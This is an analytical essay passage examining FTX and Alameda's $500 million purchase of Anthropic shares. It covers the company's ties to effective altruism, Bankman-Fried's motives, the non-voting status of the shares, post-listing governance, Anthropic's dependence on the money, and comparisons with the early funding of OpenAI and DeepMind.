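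Critics found this hard to believe from someone married to Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic. They found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which described them as "excited about effective altruism". Dario Amodei had been the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which effective altruists started as a promise to donate part of one's income. He had also written a guest post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

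Many of these critics were effective altruists, and they objected to the evasiveness more than to the ties. Some suspected the company was protecting itself from a label that Bankman-Fried had made toxic, and thought denying obvious connections would only make outsiders more suspicious. Daniela Amodei may well have changed her mind in eight years, but she could have said that she used to be enthusiastic and explained what had changed.

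She gave a better answer in a later interview, comparing Anthropic's position to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without belonging to a party. One employee, an effective altruist, has described the company similarly, as far more influenced by the movement than almost any other large firm but far less than an actual effective altruist organisation. The same employee noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists, which is a problem for the view that the movement is a single backer with a single plan.

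Anthropic probably did not need to distance itself from effective altruism to defend itself over the FTX connection. Effective altruists had more reason than most to trust Bankman-Fried, because he had promised for years to fund their causes, so a company with close ties to the movement could have misjudged him as easily as any other.

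## Testing the claims about motive, influence, dependence and other labs

Critics and defenders agree on most facts about the purchase. They disagree about why Bankman-Fried made it, whether it gave him any power over Anthropic, whether the company could have done without his money, and whether other AI labs started the same way.

### Why Bankman-Fried bought the shares

The case for calling the $500 million "EA money" starts with Bankman-Fried's beliefs. He had built his career around earning to give, and Grigera Naón relays an account in which he and Dario Amodei shared a worry about powerful AI. He still has that worry. *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a prison interview in which he told Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old podcaster, that the risk to humanity from AI was more than 10 percent and less than 50, "somewhere in the 25% range".

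In the same interview he made a purely commercial case for AI companies. The biggest sectors of the economy are worth trillions of dollars, he said, and AI will probably become one of them within a decade. Since only a few companies build the most advanced models, he thought it conservative to expect the main ones to be worth trillions. An investor could accept this argument without caring about extinction. But the interview came out the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it is poor evidence of what he expected in 2021.

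According to Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Amodei, who dealt with Bankman-Fried at the time, saw him as a good fit because he was both bullish on AI and interested in safety.

For someone who earns to give, making a profit and helping the cause are compatible motives, because a bigger profit means bigger donations. Jaan Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He reasons that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth most. If Bankman-Fried thought the same way, he was investing for both reasons.

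Bankman-Fried's beliefs about AI cannot explain the purchase on their own, because fear of AI doesn't lead everyone to invest. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought would increase the danger.

Bankman-Fried's other investments suggest that he was also behaving like an ordinary, if reckless, venture investor. His companies held more than 400 venture investments, though the one in Anthropic was unusually large. If it was part of the $3 billion of venture investments that Caroline Ellison described at the trial, it made up a sixth of that total.

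The price gives little support to the idea that FTX overpaid for ideological reasons. In 2022 an EA Forum commenter suggested that the bankruptcy estate could try to reverse the deal by making that argument. But in March 2023, after FTX had collapsed, Anthropic's reported valuation was still slightly above the one at which Alameda had bought, so an investor with no interest in AI risk could have paid the same.

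### The purchase and the Future Fund's grants

Bankman-Fried gave money away through a separate vehicle, the FTX Future Fund. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, reports that he established it in 2022, which was after Alameda had signed its first agreement with Anthropic. By November the fund had pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research. Some of this was prize money at machine learning conferences for teams that found ways to spot dangerous behaviour in neural networks. The fund had talked of giving away as much as $1 billion a year.

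The recipients of these grants fared worse than Anthropic when FTX failed. The fund's directors and advisers resigned and said they believed it could not honour most of its grants, whereas Anthropic had already received its money.

People often add FTX's investment in Anthropic to its philanthropy. One 2022 count of FTX's funding for AI groups came to over $530 million. The purchase of Anthropic shares made up $500 million of that, or about 94 percent, which leaves little more than $30 million for everyone else. The total is therefore a poor measure of FTX's philanthropy in AI.

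Bankman-Fried himself seems to distinguish between them. He told Goldfine that FTX would have been worth it if not for the fraud, and according to Dellinger, the good he pointed to was done by the Future Fund.

Messages or an investment memo from autumn 2021 could establish Bankman-Fried's motive, especially if they recorded the return he expected and how he planned to use it. Until such evidence appears, mixed motives are the most likely explanation. If his motives were mixed, "EA money" fairly describes the buyer's outlook but is misleading about the transaction, because a trading firm's investment arm bought the shares and kept the right to any profit.

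### Votes, board seats and control

In 2022, an EA Forum user asked whether FTX controlled Anthropic, then rewrote the question's title after replies made clear that the stake was far too small for that. One reply guessed that the shares might have no voting rights.

That guess was apparently right. Amodei told Big Technology that he had seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. Tallinn, who invested in the same round, also says the shares were non-voting. Both men have some reason to play down Bankman-Fried's role, but they are unlikely to have invented a detail that documents could disprove. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from spring 2022, which is on public file in Delaware, should set out the Series B voting rights.

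The papers for the stock market listing fit their account. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes two main kinds of common stock. Class A shares have one vote each, while Class N shares have the same claim on profits but no vote unless the law requires one. The old Series B shares apparently converted into Class N, as one would expect of non-voting preferred shares. This is only supporting evidence, because Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing and its 2026 rules may differ from those of 2022.

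The red flags are harder to check. Amodei described them with hindsight, almost three years after the collapse. Anthropic has also withheld votes from investors about whom it had no such doubts. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company and hold Class N shares. Google's stake is about as large as Alameda's once was, and it has no general vote either. Large technology companies may have reasons to avoid votes, such as competition law, but founders who wanted to keep control would have had a motive to deny Bankman-Fried votes whatever they thought of his character.

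If Amodei did see red flags, that weakens the defence that Bankman-Fried looked respectable at the time. Thinking someone unfit for a board is very different from suspecting him of fraud, and Amodei says the behaviour turned out "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever imagined". But Anthropic would still have had enough doubts about Bankman-Fried's character to keep him off its board, and it took his $500 million anyway.

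Since the listing, Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have shared control:

| Who votes | What they hold | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T shares | Elects four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders | One Class F share | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | Class A shares | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
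| Amazon, Google and other partners | Class N shares | No general vote |

The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trustees will often prevail. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, because they can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Whether the trustees or the founders prevail, an outside investor with Alameda's old shares would have no say in who sits on the board.

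Effective altruists have had more direct influence over who sits on Anthropic's board. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's leaders, had a part in choosing the company's directors while serving on the Trust. Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment never gave him a part in that choice.

### Influence without votes

An investor without voting rights can still shape a company by making its plans affordable. Bankman-Fried's money helped Anthropic experiment with much larger models, whether or not he ever offered an opinion. Gebru's argument that donors change which AI work gets funded depends only on this kind of influence.

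The plan came from Anthropic's founders, however, and they had started the company on that basis before Bankman-Fried invested. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that they left OpenAI as a group of people who trusted each other and shared two beliefs. They thought that larger models would keep improving, and that someone also had to work on alignment, because extra computing power does not set a model's values. Bankman-Fried may have helped their plan win out over others.

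A company may also try to please an investor who could fund its next round, and Bankman-Fried was an obvious candidate until FTX collapsed. Any leverage this gave him lasted about thirteen months after the first agreement. From November 2022 the shares belonged to a bankruptcy estate whose managers wanted to repay creditors and had no interest in AI policy.

Anthropic's present investors have more to bargain with. Zinner explains that several of them also supply the company with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Investors may also disagree with one another. During the company's dispute with the US military, Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its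 Pentagon standoff* that some of them had opposite views.

Neither Amodei nor Bankman-Fried, in his account of the deal, mentions any attempt by the investor to change what Anthropic did. Their correspondence from 2021 and 2022 would be better evidence, since neither man has much reason to volunteer such a story now. Tallinn thinks it plausible, though he isn't sure, that the founders helped their early recruiting by pointing to "aligned" investors. That would also be influence, but most of it would have come from the people who invested before Bankman-Fried.

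### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Alameda supplied $500 million, or 71 percent, of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion, of which Alameda's contribution was about 0.35 percent. Anthropic (2026) reported that it received about $91.6 billion more from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of Class N shares to seven technology companies. Alameda's contribution is now a little under 0.2 percent of the total.

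Each side can choose a percentage that suits its case, but neither percentage measures dependence well. Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion in October, so since its founding it had spent about $10 billion more than its customers paid it. Alameda's $500 million equals about 5 percent of that $10 billion, and it came early, when the company had almost no income.

According to figures from the prospectus that SmartAsset reproduces, Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure. Without Alameda's money, the first two rounds would have brought in $204 million, less than half of that spending. Anthropic would have had to find another large investor or build smaller models.

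Other large investors arrived fairly soon. Google put in about $300 million, in a deal that became public in February 2023, ten months after Anthropic announced the Series B. Amazon followed in September 2023, promising up to $4 billion. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Amazon to invest up to USD4 billion in Anthropic* reasoned that if $4 billion bought a minority stake, the whole company must be worth at least $8 billion, compared with a reported $4.6 billion in June. Amazon did not have to pay the full amount at once, which weakens this calculation, but demand for the shares was clearly rising fast.

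These deals don't prove that anyone else would have paid $500 million in October 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and after that technology companies were much keener to own part of a rival. By then Anthropic also had another year of work to show them, some of which Alameda had paid for.

Tallinn is the best-informed witness on what other funding Anthropic could have raised. He says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did other companies founded by people from OpenAI. A critic who wished nobody had funded Anthropic agreed that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists. But Tallinn was mainly defending his own part in the Series A, and an investor accused of speeding up AI has an interest in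 believing the money would have come anyway.

Eric Schmidt's investment supports him to some extent. Schmidt told Big Technology that he had "essentially no data" about revenue, market or product when he invested, and that he chose to invest because of the people and expected "a very interesting research lab". At least one rich investor from outside effective altruism therefore backed the founders very early. But Schmidt already knew Amodei socially, and his investment in the smaller Series A doesn't show that someone else would have replaced the $500 million in the next round. Neither Tallinn nor Amodei names anyone who offered to replace it.

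The first agreement dates from October 2021, when start-up investment was near the top of a boom and Anthropic would have had a reasonable chance of finding the money elsewhere. By the following spring, technology shares had fallen and investors were more cautious. Evidence of rival offers from either period, or of Anthropic's bank balance at the end of 2022, would help to settle whether the company needed FTX's money.

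Anthropic would probably have survived without Alameda's money, but it might have had different owners. Venture capitalists who lead a large round usually ask for voting rights and a board seat, and Bankman-Fried received neither. The most lasting effect of his investment may therefore have been to let Anthropic's founders build a company that needed a lot of capital without giving up control.

### OpenAI and DeepMind

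Worried investors also helped start the other two best-known labs. The table compares each lab's early backers with the first large technology company to invest in it.

| Lab | Early backers who took AI risk seriously | Form of their money | First large technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn | Shares | Google, which bought the lab in 2014 |
| OpenAI (2015) | Elon Musk, later Open Philanthropy | Donations | Microsoft, $1 billion in 2019 |
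| Anthropic (2021) | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried | Shares | Google, about $300 million |

OpenAI is the closest comparison, because effective altruists put money into it too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was a seventeenth of what Alameda later paid for its Anthropic shares, yet it gained the foundation a formal say that Bankman-Fried never had. It was also small beside the $1 billion that Musk and others had pledged, although donors eventually gave much less than that. The OpenAI grant is better evidence than the FTX stake that effective altruists have used money to gain a say in an AI lab.

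Musk, by contrast, decided to fund a competitor to Google because he worried that Google could gain a lasting hold on AI, according to Big Technology. Kahn puts Musk and Sam Altman among investors who share many effective altruist beliefs about advanced AI without necessarily belonging to the movement. The label "EA money" fits DeepMind even less well because its founders started it a year before effective altruists settled on a name for themselves.

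A modest version of the critics' claim therefore holds for all three labs, which got some of their early funding from people who thought AI might be extremely dangerous or extremely valuable, and often both. The stronger claim, that effective altruists financed the leading labs, fits Anthropic's first two rounds and a minor part of OpenAI's early funding. Going further would require knowing how much each early investor put into DeepMind, which was a private company.

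Even if the modest claim is true, it doesn't follow that AI development depended on such people. Amodei first noticed how steadily models improve with size while working at Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had given Andrew Ng's team a $100 million budget. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Both companies paid for this research out of their ordinary business.
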